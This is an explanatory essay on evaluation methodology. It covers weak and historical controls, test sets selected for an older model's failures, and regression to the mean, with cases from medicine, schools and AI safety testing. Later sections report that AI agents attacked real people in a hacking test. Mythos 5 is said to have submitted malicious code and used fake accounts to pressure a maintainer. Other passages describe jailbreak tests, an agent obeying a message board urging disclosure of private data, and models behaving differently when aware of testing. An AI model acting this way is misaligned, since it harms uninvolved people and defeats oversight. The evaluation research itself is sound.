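If the researchers had tested only the free ride against no message, they would have reported that it increased vaccination by 19%. The plain reminder did slightly better than the ride. Because only 50,000 people were offered the ride, sampling error could hide a true benefit over the reminder of up to about 0.2 percentage points, but even that would be far less than expected. A panel of 163 behavioural scientists had predicted that the ride would beat every other message, and the White House had backed a similar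 scheme in 2021 without evaluating it.

The texts also raised flu vaccinations by an average of 0.34 points, even though they didn't mention flu shots. Presumably the reminders brought people into a pharmacy where they could get both vaccines. Milkman and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the eight effects from one another.

Randomisation had made a systematic difference between the groups very unlikely, but the researchers still compared them. The groups' numbers of past COVID-19 vaccinations differed by more than chance would explain. This happened because CVS sometimes updated a customer's old records when a reminder brought that person in, so the reminders had changed the data used to check whether the groups started out alike. A safer check uses only information recorded before the interventions begin.

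### A clean sweep by random rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on using it to improve language models' reasoning. In one of them, researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with six different reward schemes, and all six raised its score on the MATH-500 problem set. Rewarding correct answers added 28.8 points, but rewarding answers that matched a wrong label still added 24.6, and giving rewards at random added 21.4.

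Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so these gains can't all come from learning better mathematics. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the control's score was too low. The paper reported a score of 49% for the untrained model, while a standardised evaluation gave about 64%. Measured from the higher figure, the weakest of the six schemes, which rewarded only the format of the answer, gained about 1 point instead of 16.4. But this calculation compares scores from two different test setups, and the better setup might have raised the trained model's score as well. The fair check is to score both models' answers in the same way. To do that, other researchers need either the models or their individual answers, and Chandak and colleagues asked for the release of both.

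Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran this kind of check on other models. Many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a "box" command. Untrained models often state the answer in an ordinary sentence instead, and some programs then count it as missing. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts either form. For four pairs of trained and untrained models, on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the copied programs and 4.0 with the program that accepts either form. Of the pooled apparent gain, 82% came from where the models wrote their answers. For a larger pair, trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain did, so an evaluator can't subtract 82% from every published gain.

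Memorization may also explain some of the sweep on MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen widely used test problems during its original training. On new problems that it could not have seen, accurate rewards produced steady improvement, but random or wrong ones did not. One reading is that almost any further training helped the model recall answers it already knew. If so, the arms did share a real effect, but it was better recall of these problems, which would not help with new ones.

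### When the control is weak

Sometimes a comparison is fair except that the control is a poor version of what people already use, a well-known problem in search engine research. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected a decade of results on the test collections of TREC, an evaluation programme in which research groups run their systems on the same documents and queries. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved overall. The controls were generally weak, and many scored below the median of the systems originally entered in TREC.

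*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, covers 108 publications from 1998 to 2008. On one standard collection, Terrier, a free search system available since 2005, beat all but four of the results published after its release. Researchers could have used it as their control, but few used any standard system. The survey could detect progress, since scores on a different task, finding key web pages, rose over the years.

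The individual improvements may all have been real. A technique that corrects a fault good systems don't have will beat a weak control every time but add nothing to a good system. A safety team that compares eight filters with an unprotected chatbot may find that all eight work, but a company that already has a filter learns little from this about whether to replace it.

Weak controls are still common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) covers research on models of networks such as molecules. In 67.1% of the papers examined, the result reported for at least one method was significantly worse than a result another paper had already published for the same method. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 understated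 how well the standard methods perform.

To check for a weak control, the evaluator can look up the best reported result for the same method on the same test. A much better reported result is a reason to re-run the control more carefully. Copying that result into the table instead would introduce a new reference population.

### Comparing the gap with the spread

An evaluator can do a useful first check on a results table without statistical software. The *gap* is the average of the arms minus the control, and the *spread* is the difference between the best arm and the worst. The table below gives both, in percentage points and ignoring the sign, for three of the clean sweeps described so far.

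| Comparison | Arms | Gap | Spread | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbot interventions | 3 | 14 | 6 | Easier prompts for the arms |
| COVID-19 booster reminders | 8 | 1.05 | 0.26 | Mostly the reminder itself |
| Reward schemes on MATH-500 | 6 | 23.7 | 12.4 | Disputed: memorised problems, an under-scored control, or both |

In every row the gap is about twice the spread or more. If eight interventions rest on eight different ideas, it would be a coincidence for all of them to help by nearly the same amount. A single cause that raises every arm's result is a simpler explanation, so a large gap with a small spread should make a reader suspicious. But the table looks much the same whether that cause is a shared ingredient, a weak control or a population gap. The reminders had the largest gap relative to their spread, and their benefit was real.

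A large gap can also be a warning. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) first compared new training recipes with accuracies stored in a public collection of models, then retrained most of the controls. Recipes with larger apparent gains tended to have stored accuracies further below those of the retrained controls. One apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 points against the retrained control. Picking the largest gains from a long list will therefore tend to pick the comparisons with the worst controls.

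The spread between arms is harder to interpret in small studies, because chance alone separates their scores. Eight identical arms with a true harm rate of 12%, each tested on its own 100 prompts, would typically span about 9 points from best to worst. A floor effect can also make the arms look alike: if all eight interventions nearly eliminate harmful answers, their harm rates will all be just above zero even if they work in quite different ways, and separating them would require harder prompts.

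A large spread between interventions doesn't show that the control is a fair comparison either. Suppose five interventions change the harm rate by −20, −10, 0, +5 and +10 points, but they are tested on easier prompts than the control, which lowers each of their scores by 14 points. All five then beat the control, with a spread of 30 points and an average gap of 17. Two of them actually raise the harm rate, but they appear in the table as weak improvements.

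## Checking whether the test cases were chosen for the reference's failures

Once chance and a shared ingredient look unlikely, the evaluator checks how the test cases were chosen. AI companies often build safety tests from conversations that went wrong. A *failure-selected set* consists of cases that an earlier model answered badly. If that earlier model is also the control, every newer model starts with an advantage.

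The arms still have an advantage when they run on the same prompts as the control. Sharing prompts makes the population gap zero, but somebody picked those prompts by looking at the control's mistakes, so the difference between the models can be far larger on them than on the requests users send.

### Two biases in one set

Suppose a company has 10,000 prompts. Its old model fails 1% of the time on 9,000 of them and 30% of the time on the other 1,000 (the weak prompts). Running the model once on each prompt produces about 90 failures from the first group and 300 from the second. The company keeps only these roughly 390 prompts as a test set.

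If the company runs the old model on the 390 prompts again, the model fails on 23% of them. About one of the 90 prompts from the first group will fail again, because those failures were flukes, and so will about 90 of the 300 weak prompts. The drop from 100% to 23% is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. Francis Galton described it in 1886, after finding that the children of very tall parents were tall on average, but less so than their parents. For the same reason, a council that puts speed cameras where there were the most crashes last year will probably see fewer crashes at those sites this year, even if the cameras do nothing.

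Now suppose the company tests a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. It also has 1,000 weak prompts, but they are drawn independently from the 10,000, so about one in ten of the 390 prompts will be weak for the new model. It therefore fails on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9% of the 390.

| Answers to the 390 selected prompts | Failure rate on the set | Failure rate on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
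| Old model, original run | 100% | 3.9% |
| Old model, run again | 23% | 3.9% |
| Equally safe model that shares half of the old model's weak prompts | 13% | 3.9% |
| Equally safe model with independent weak prompts | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Re-running the old model therefore removes the noise, but the prompts are still selected for that model's particular weaknesses. The company could truthfully report that the new model failed 83% less often on the same prompts under the same conditions, even though the two models are equally safe.

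The same result holds in general. Let pᵢ be the old model's chance of failing on prompt i, qᵢ the new model's, and p̄ and q̄ their averages over all the prompts. A prompt enters the set with probability pᵢ, so the new model's expected failure rate on the set is

(average of pᵢqᵢ) / p̄ = q̄ + Cov(p, q) / p̄

For the old model, q equals p, so the formula becomes p̄ + Var(p)/p̄. In the example, that is 3.9% + 19.4%, or 23.3%. A new model's score includes the extra 19.4 points only to the extent that it tends to fail on the same prompts as the old model.

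A careful company might confirm each failure by running the old model a second time and keeping only the prompts that failed twice. This leaves hardly any noise in the set, but it makes the comparison less fair. About 91 prompts remain, nearly all of them weak, and the old model fails on 30% of them when it runs again. The new model still fails on 3.9%, so its false advantage grows from 19 points to 26.

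A less safe model can also beat the old model on the original 390 prompts. If the new model were weak on half of the 10,000 prompts, it would fail on 15.5% of the full set, four times as often as the old model. Yet it would fail on only 15.5% of the 390 prompts, compared with 23% for the old model.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The main test of disallowed content in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. OpenAI introduced the set because models were getting close to perfect scores on the earlier tests, and built it around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The card's description of the set doesn't name those models.

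OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores for four models in nine categories, such as harassment and self-harm. If we take the oldest model, GPT-5.1, as the control, the three later models do better in 22 of 27 comparisons, tie in three and do worse in two. But GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. A test set built around the failures of GPT-5.1 or its predecessors could produce this pattern, and so could a real improvement after GPT-5.1 followed by a plateau.

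OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) presents the older models' scores as a guide to "relative performance". OpenAI ran the latest versions of those models instead of counting their original bad answers, which removes the noise. It also warns that error rates on the test set are not representative of average traffic. That warning covers only the level of the scores, but selection also distorts the comparison between models.

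OpenAI tests its models for false statements using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. On this set, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. For Astra, OpenAI also measured how often a model repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. This second measure is more exposed to selection, because an earlier model made that exact error at least once, while a new model that makes just as many errors will usually make different ones.

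The clearest case is Astra's test against known jailbreaks. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to defeat its past models, then ran those prompts on Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The two older models refused less often, which OpenAI calls "expected" because the attacks were aimed at earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training. That is a good check on whether Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but both attackers wrote their prompts to defeat models other than Astra.

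Other results in the same document suggest that Astra really is more robust. In a second jailbreak test, the attackers could read each model's answers and change their approach over several turns, so every model faced attacks adapted to it. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, not selected for difficulty, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement in the first jailbreak test is therefore probably real, but that test can't show how large it is.

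Designers can also select for failures by revising a scenario until a model misbehaves. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test to get agents to use a message board that urged them to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. That difference is less credible if the designers were watching Sol as they revised the test, because they would have been adjusting it to Sol's weaknesses.

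Choosing test cases that one model failed distorts a comparison less when that model isn't being compared. OpenAI's test of gender bias uses more than 600 prompts on which an older, smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias. The GPT-5.4 card compares three GPT-5 models on these prompts, and they score about the same. None of the prompts were chosen for these three models' failures, but one model could still be at a disadvantage if its weaknesses are more like GPT-4o-mini's. OpenAI divides the scores by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use, because it chose prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, but the right divisor could easily differ between models.

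### Comparing the predictions with production

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compares how well two sets of prompts predict a new model's behaviour after release: prompts OpenAI had selected for failures, and a random sample of ordinary traffic.

For the random sample, Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random from conversations with the previous model. They deleted everything after each message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release it graded the new model's real conversations the same way. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The failure-selected prompts, which they call Challenging Prompts, were the ones in the system cards and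 cover only nine kinds of disallowed content.

The four models were released in sequence, which gives three changes from one model to the next. Across nine categories, that made 27 chances to predict whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The failure-selected prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of those 13 cases, and the random sample did so in 12.

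That is less decisive than it sounds, because three of the six misses were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to the selected prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which counts as wrong. Without the ties, the selected prompts score 7 out of 10, against 9 out of 10. Only one of the other three misses is the kind that selection against an older model would cause, where the newer model looked better on the selected prompts but did worse in production. In the other two, the newer model looked worse but did better.

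All 27 predictions are less lopsided:

| Release | Selected prompts | Production | Selected prompts correct | Random sample correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 8 worse, 1 tie | 5 worse, 4 better | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 8 better, 1 tie | 3 worse, 6 better | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 6 worse, 2 better, 1 tie | 6 worse, 3 better | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

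The second row looks like a false clean sweep, since all eight untied categories improved on the selected prompts but three got worse in production. Per 100,000 replies, disallowed sexual content rose from 53 to 89, help with violent wrongdoing from 20 to 25, and depictions of violence only from 11.3 to 11.4. But the random sample, whose conversations weren't picked for GPT-5.1's failures, also predicted an improvement in all three. Something other than selection must therefore be able to produce the same mistakes, perhaps a difference between the test setup and the real product.

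The first row is even harder to explain by selection against the older model. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in all eight categories where the two didn't tie, including four that improved in production. If the prompts had been chosen from GPT-5's failures, GPT-5.1 should have had the advantage.

The first two rows together also suggest that many of the selected prompts may have been GPT-5.1's own failures. GPT-5.1 did worse on them than the models on either side of it in every untied category. In production, it was also the worst of the three in some categories, such as hate and harassment, but it had the *lowest* rate for sexual content and violent wrongdoing. This explanation is only a guess, since Williams and colleagues don't report which model failed on which prompt, and the set may be older than GPT-5.1. Someone at OpenAI could probably settle it by looking up which model wrote each of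 the original bad answers.

The selected prompts can also show an improvement correctly but exaggerate its size. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero on the selected prompts, but the rate in production fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues converted each selected-prompt score into a forecast of the production rate, using the scores and production rates of the three earlier models. For non-violent crime, this forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, whereas the forecast from the random sample was 12.0. The random sample gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat the result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

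The study therefore gives a reason to prefer ordinary traffic for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it does not isolate selection as the cause, because the two sets also differed in other ways. The random sample came from the previous model's recent users, while the failure-selected prompts were a standing test that OpenAI reuses across releases. To isolate selection, researchers could take two equally large sets of conversations from the same weeks and topics, one chosen at random and the other for the old model's failures, and run both models on both sets. With a third set, chosen for an unrelated model's failures, they could measure how much of the difference comes from hard prompts in general and how much from the old model's own weaknesses.

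### Filtering against a model

Researchers had already run something close to that experiment on an older kind of language model. In *adversarial filtering*, the makers of a test use a model, the *adversary*, to find and remove the easy questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four existing tests of reading and common sense separately with each of 18 adversaries, then ran all 18 models on every filtered version.

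The filtering method trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions. It removes every question that enough of the classifiers get right, then repeats until there are few left to remove. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

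The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, but hardest for the adversary, the model that had done the filtering. When Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version it had filtered itself, almost every model dropped several places. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, and no model rose. The researchers trained the models for the final test separately from the ones that did the filtering, so the drops weren't just bad luck in one training run. Much as in the example with 390 prompts, a newly trained copy of the model had the same weaknesses as the original.

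People can also do the filtering. For a test called ANLI, crowdworkers wrote questions and saw at once whether an adversary model got them wrong. RoBERTa-Large was the adversary in the second and third rounds. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested on those rounds scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Difficulty alone can push a model's score down to chance, but a score well below chance suggests that somebody picked questions on which that model is confidently wrong. An evaluator can look for the same sign in a table of multiple-choice results.

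Phang and colleagues also found that the order of the models changed with the choice of adversary, even when they ignored each model's result when it was its own adversary. One likely reason is that the scores were so close that a few questions could change the order. Strong adversaries also tended to leave behind questions on which the human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended on the most disputed labels. A safety team that collects its old model's failures may have the same problem, because some "failures" will be the judge's mistakes. For example, when OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's low score on hate, it traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

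TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has a milder version of the problem. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right. They kept 437 questions, then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. Anyone who uses GPT-3 as a control can therefore compare its score on the two sets. A newer model's lead over GPT-3 is more believable if it is about as large on the 380 questions as on the 437, although the researchers had the experience of testing the first set when they wrote the second.

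Newer benchmarks use stronger adversaries. Humanity's Last Exam (2025), a collection of expert-level questions, accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. Those models still scored above zero on the finished exam, partly because a model's answers vary between attempts. This is regression to the mean. Their scores remain low, but are little help in comparing them with a model released a month later. Phang and colleagues recommend against judging such a test's difficulty by the scores of the models used to build it.

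### When the new set is harder for everyone

Selection can also make every arm lose, as it did with the second ImageNet test set. Engstrom and colleagues found that the selection bias came from noise in the measure of image quality, which was the share of human judges who agreed that a photograph showed the object on its label. Recht and colleagues didn't select the images based on any model's failures.

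A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. A judge accepts the label on a clear photograph 90% of the time and the label on an unclear one half the time. Clear photographs make up 80% of the original test set but only 20% of the rougher pool the replicators draw from. Ten judges look at each photograph, and the replicators compare photographs whose labels exactly eight judges accepted.

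A clear photograph gets eight votes about 19% of the time, and an unclear one about 4% of the time. Among photographs with eight votes, 95% of those from the original set are therefore clear, but only 52% of those from the rougher pool are. Eight votes is slightly fewer than a clear photograph usually gets and far more than an unclear one usually gets. If ten new judges looked at the same photographs, the acceptance rate for the original ones would rise to 88%, because nearly all of them are clear. The rate for the new ones would fall to 71%, closer to their pool's average of 58%, because almost half of them are unclear. The new group is harder, even though the replicators believe they have matched the two.

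If the control's score came from the original set, re-running the control on the new photographs would fix the comparison, because no model's mistakes influenced which photographs were chosen. When test cases are chosen because the control failed on them, re-running it is not enough, and the evaluator also needs cases chosen without regard to those failures.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which involved several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to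 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

The institute then replayed that case in a simulation and published the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven models a summary of the work up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, added varying amounts of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the models continue. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also attacked frequently, but a later Claude model, Opus 5.5,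 never did.

For comparisons with Mythos 5, the replay has the same problem as a failure-selected set. The researchers chose the scenario because Mythos 5 had failed in it, and they replayed the worst of those failures. They also started the replay after Mythos 5 had settled on a plan, when much of what might have gone differently was already fixed. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its original runs, but in the replay it attacked every time unless the summary explicitly told it not to. Nobody looked for the moment when Opus 5.5 would be most likely to do something similar.

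The original runs are better evidence that Mythos 5 was worse than the other models tested at the time, because each began at the start of the task. Nine of its 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of the other models' 79. The institute looked closely at this test because something had gone wrong in it, so even this comparison involves some selection.

This selection affects comparisons among the other six models less, because none of them supplied the scenario. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 attacked frequently and Opus 5.5 didn't. Selection for Mythos 5's failures doesn't obviously explain that difference, though it could explain part of it if the earlier Opus models are more like Mythos 5 than Opus 5.5 is. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from another company, also attacked frequently, so the scenario doesn't lead only Mythos 5 and its relatives to attack. But all of these models started from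 a plan that Mythos 5 had made, so the replay shows whether a model will continue an attack, not whether it would start one.

Awareness of being tested seems a more important explanation here than the choice of test cases. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it was too aware of the simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour. Choosing scenarios more fairly would not settle that disagreement.

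The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and an opportunity to attack people unconnected with it, and ran eight models on them. Models other than Mythos 5 also attacked in these scenarios. The larger set no longer depends on the details of a single transcript, but it still tests for the kind of misbehaviour Mythos 5 is known for, so a model that typically fails by leaking private data, for example, would do well on all 100.

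### Uses of a failure-selected set

Defenders of failure-selected sets can reply that these sets were never meant to predict average behaviour. Serious failures are often too rare to show up in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarises the study by Williams and colleagues, puts the limit of the random sample at about one failure in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and red-teaming for rarer failures.

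GPT-5's replies contained harassment for 24% of the selected prompts and 0.032% of ordinary messages, so a tester who wanted 100 examples would need roughly 400 selected prompts or 300,000 ordinary ones. For extremism, GPT-5's rate in ordinary traffic was about one in a million, which would make searching that traffic for examples impractical.

A failure-selected set is also the right test of whether a new model still makes the mistakes that hurt the old model's users, as long as the evaluator doesn't mistake the result for a measure of overall safety. The set shows which of the old model's failures the new model has fixed, but it misses most of the failures the new model has introduced. In the invented example, the new model appeared to handle most of the prompts the old model was weak on, while being weak on just as many others.

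The company can check for this by reversing the roles. It runs the new model once on a fresh batch of 10,000 prompts of the same kind, keeps the roughly 390 prompts it fails on, and gives those to both models. If the two are equally safe and their weak prompts are independent, the new model now fails on 23% and the old one on 3.9%, the reverse of the first result. Doing better on the old model's failures is therefore not enough to show that the new model is safer. A safer model should also produce fewer failures than the old one from the same number of fresh prompts.

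The company can also repair the original set if it keeps some of the prompts that the old model passed. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for rare harms, in which testers over-sample risky conversations and then correct for the over-sampling. In the example, the company could keep the 390 failures and a random 1,000 of the 9,610 passes, and count each sampled pass 9.61 times. On a new run, the old model would fail on 23% of the earlier failures and about 3.1% of the earlier passes, and the new model would fail on 3.9% of each. The weighted average is 3.9% for both.

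## Checking whether the control was measured earlier or in another setup

Even with fairly chosen test cases, a control can mislead if it was measured years before the arms or with different equipment. A *concurrent control* runs at the same time as the arms, on the same cases and with the same scoring. A *historical control* is a result from an earlier study or run.

Suppose a hospital tries five new drugs on this year's pneumonia patients and compares their death rates with that of patients it treated ten years ago. The hospital may now see milder cases. Its nurses may have become better at preventing other infections. Doctors may now diagnose pneumonia from scans that detect smaller infections, so the diagnosis covers healthier people. The hospital may also have switched from counting deaths within 30 days to counting deaths before discharge, which misses patients who die at home. Each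 change would lower the measured death rate even if the hospital still used the old treatment. Together they make up the population gap, which makes all five drugs look better by the same amount.

### Old controls in medicine

In *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (1982), Sacks, Chalmers and Smith compared 50 randomised trials with 56 historically controlled trials of the same six therapies. The therapy did better than the control in 44 of the 56 historically controlled trials (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%).

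The treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial. The results disagreed mostly because the historical controls generally did worse than the randomised ones. Adjusting for known risk factors, where the data allowed it, made little difference. Some of the randomised trials were probably too small to detect a useful benefit, so the 20% figure may be too low, but small samples don't explain why the historical controls did worse.

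The statistician Altman, who cites this comparison, calls the usual design seriously flawed. It compares two consecutive series of patients at the same hospital. One problem is that researchers plan how to follow the later patients but have to reconstruct what happened to the earlier ones.

Results can drift even when the treatment stays the same. Testing Treatments' *Comparing patients given treatments today with apparently similar patients given other treatments* describes 19 cases in which similar patients with advanced lung cancer received identical treatment at different times. The annual death rates ranged from 24% better to 46% worse. Some of that range must be chance, since the most extreme of 19 comparisons will look large even if nothing has changed. But a historical control could have made an inert drug look useful or dangerous.

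The problem also affects other controls that researchers choose without randomising. *Bias in Treatment Assignment in Controlled Clinical Trials* (1983) compared studies of heart attack treatments. Death rates differed significantly between the treated and control groups in 8.8% of the studies where the recruiting doctors couldn't know which treatment came next, 24.4% of the randomised studies where they might have known, and 58.1% of the non-randomised studies. The groups differed on some risk factor from the start in 14.0%, 26.7% and 58.1% of these studies, respectively.

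Historical controls can still be good enough when an effect is dramatic. If some patients now survive a disease that used to kill everyone, better nursing is an unlikely explanation. But historical controls are not enough to show that a new treatment lowers the death rate by 20%, because death rates differed by more than that between groups of lung cancer patients who received identical treatment.

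### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Changed definitions can make every subgroup's results improve even though no patient does better. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke credited to the comedian that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had higher six-month survival overall and in each of the three main stages. They also had many scans that weren't available in the earlier period, which revealed small metastases (tumours that have spread to other parts of the body) that doctors would previously have missed.

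An invented group of 100 patients shows how this works:

| Patients | Number | Alive after six months | Stage without the scanner | Stage with the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | 40 | 32 | Early | Early |
| Spread that only the scanner detects | 20 | 10 | Early | Late |
| Obvious spread | 40 | 8 | Late | Late |

Without the scanner, 42 of the 60 early-stage patients (70%) and 8 of the 40 late-stage patients (20%) survive. With it, 32 of 40 early-stage patients (80%) and 18 of 60 late-stage patients (30%) survive. Survival rises by 10 points in both stages, but the same 50 people survive. The 20 patients who changed stage were sicker than the others in the early group and healthier than the others in the late group, so moving them raised both survival rates.

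Reclassification can't change the overall survival rate, so it couldn't explain the overall improvement. Feinstein and colleagues found that the later patients also had a favourable shift in "zero time", the moment from which survival is counted. If a scan finds a tumour three months earlier, a patient who would have died five months after diagnosis dies eight months after it, and so counts as a six-month survivor without living any longer. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which new scanners don't alter, the two cohorts had similar survival.

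A safety team that reports harm rates by risk category could make the same mistake. If an updated classifier moves prompts of intermediate risk from "low risk" to "high risk", the rate of harmful answers drops in both categories even though the answers are the same. The team can avoid this by sorting the old and new prompts with the same classifier.

### Fifty states above average

The best-known case of every group beating an old control comes from American schools. West Virginia's third graders scored at the 65th percentile on a national test, although the state had the second-lowest income per person in the country and the third-lowest college entrance scores. John Jacob Cannell, a doctor there, wondered which states could be below average if West Virginia was above it.

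Cannell (1987) surveyed all 50 states for *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* and found none below the national norm at the elementary level. Thirty-two states tested these pupils statewide, and all 32 scored above the norm. In each of the other 18, most of the districts surveyed did too. Of the 3,503 districts with results, 82% were above average. Education Week (1987) reported that in South Carolina, which ranked 47th in income and graduation rates, 62.9% of fourth graders beat the national average on one test. The pattern became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio show's fictional town where "all the children are above average".

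This was possible because the national norm was based on earlier pupils' scores, not the current national average. A publisher gave each new test to a sample of pupils, the *norm group*, and compared later pupils with it, usually for eight to ten years. A pupil at the 65th percentile had done better than 65% of the norm group, but not necessarily better than 65% of the pupils taking the test that year. The norm group was therefore a historical control, and the states were 50 arms compared with it.

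The publishers said that pupils had improved since the norms were set. According to Education Week (1988), average scores on the California Achievement Test rose by about 10 percentile points in both reading and mathematics between 1978 and 1985. If so, an average pupil in 1985 would have scored at about the 60th percentile on the 1978 norms, and many below-average states would have scored above the 50th.

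Cannell didn't believe this, because states using newly normed tests were already above average in the first year, before the norms had time to age. Arkansas and Oklahoma, for example, scored around the 60th percentile on a test that its publisher had normed only the year before. Cannell thought the norms had been wrong from the start, partly because the norm groups included more special education pupils than the states later tested. He attributed the steady gains in later years to schools teaching the actual test questions. Scores in Washington, D.C., fell by 20 percentile points when it replaced a 17-year-old test with a newer one, although some states switched tests without any drop.

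Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990), in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, followed up Cannell's survey. According to Koretz (1996), in *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability*, they confirmed that an implausible share of states and districts was above average, and concluded that old norms may have accounted for part of the inflation. The size of that part depends on the test. They found that the median third-grade mathematics score changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentile points a year across publishers. With seven-year-old norms, an average pupil would score about 15 points too high on one test and 7 points too low on another.

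Some of the effect attributed to old norms may also come from teaching to the test. Publishers drew their norm groups heavily from districts that already used their tests. If those districts had been coaching pupils, the next norm group would score higher, which would look like a national improvement. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that schools had little reason to coach for, showed much smaller gains than many state and local tests.

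*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and two colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment in one school district that separated the two explanations better. In the last year that the district used one mathematics test, its third graders scored at the 65th percentile. It then switched to a competing test, and the score fell to the 52nd. Four years after the switch, the researchers gave the old test to a random sample of classrooms, and the median was at the 48th percentile. The test and its norms were the same both times, so the age of the norms can't explain the 17-point drop. Other classrooms took a parallel version of the new test and matched the district's official results, which suggests that pupils tried just as hard for the researchers. However, these were different children from those tested four years earlier, and the result comes from only one district.

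Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, accepts that the scores were inflated but blames lax security rather than pressure to raise scores. All but one of the tests in Cannell's reports had no formal consequences for pupils or teachers, and school officials could look at the questions in advance and reuse them for years. The cause of the inflation matters for deciding how to run school tests, but it matters less for judging the comparison, because in either case the norm group hadn't practised the questions.

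The controversy led many publishers to update their norms sooner, but test scores can still drift from an independent measure. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) find that trends on state tests overstate trends on the national assessment by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. For a pupil in the middle of the distribution, that is about 2 percentile points, which would add up to about 8 over eight years.

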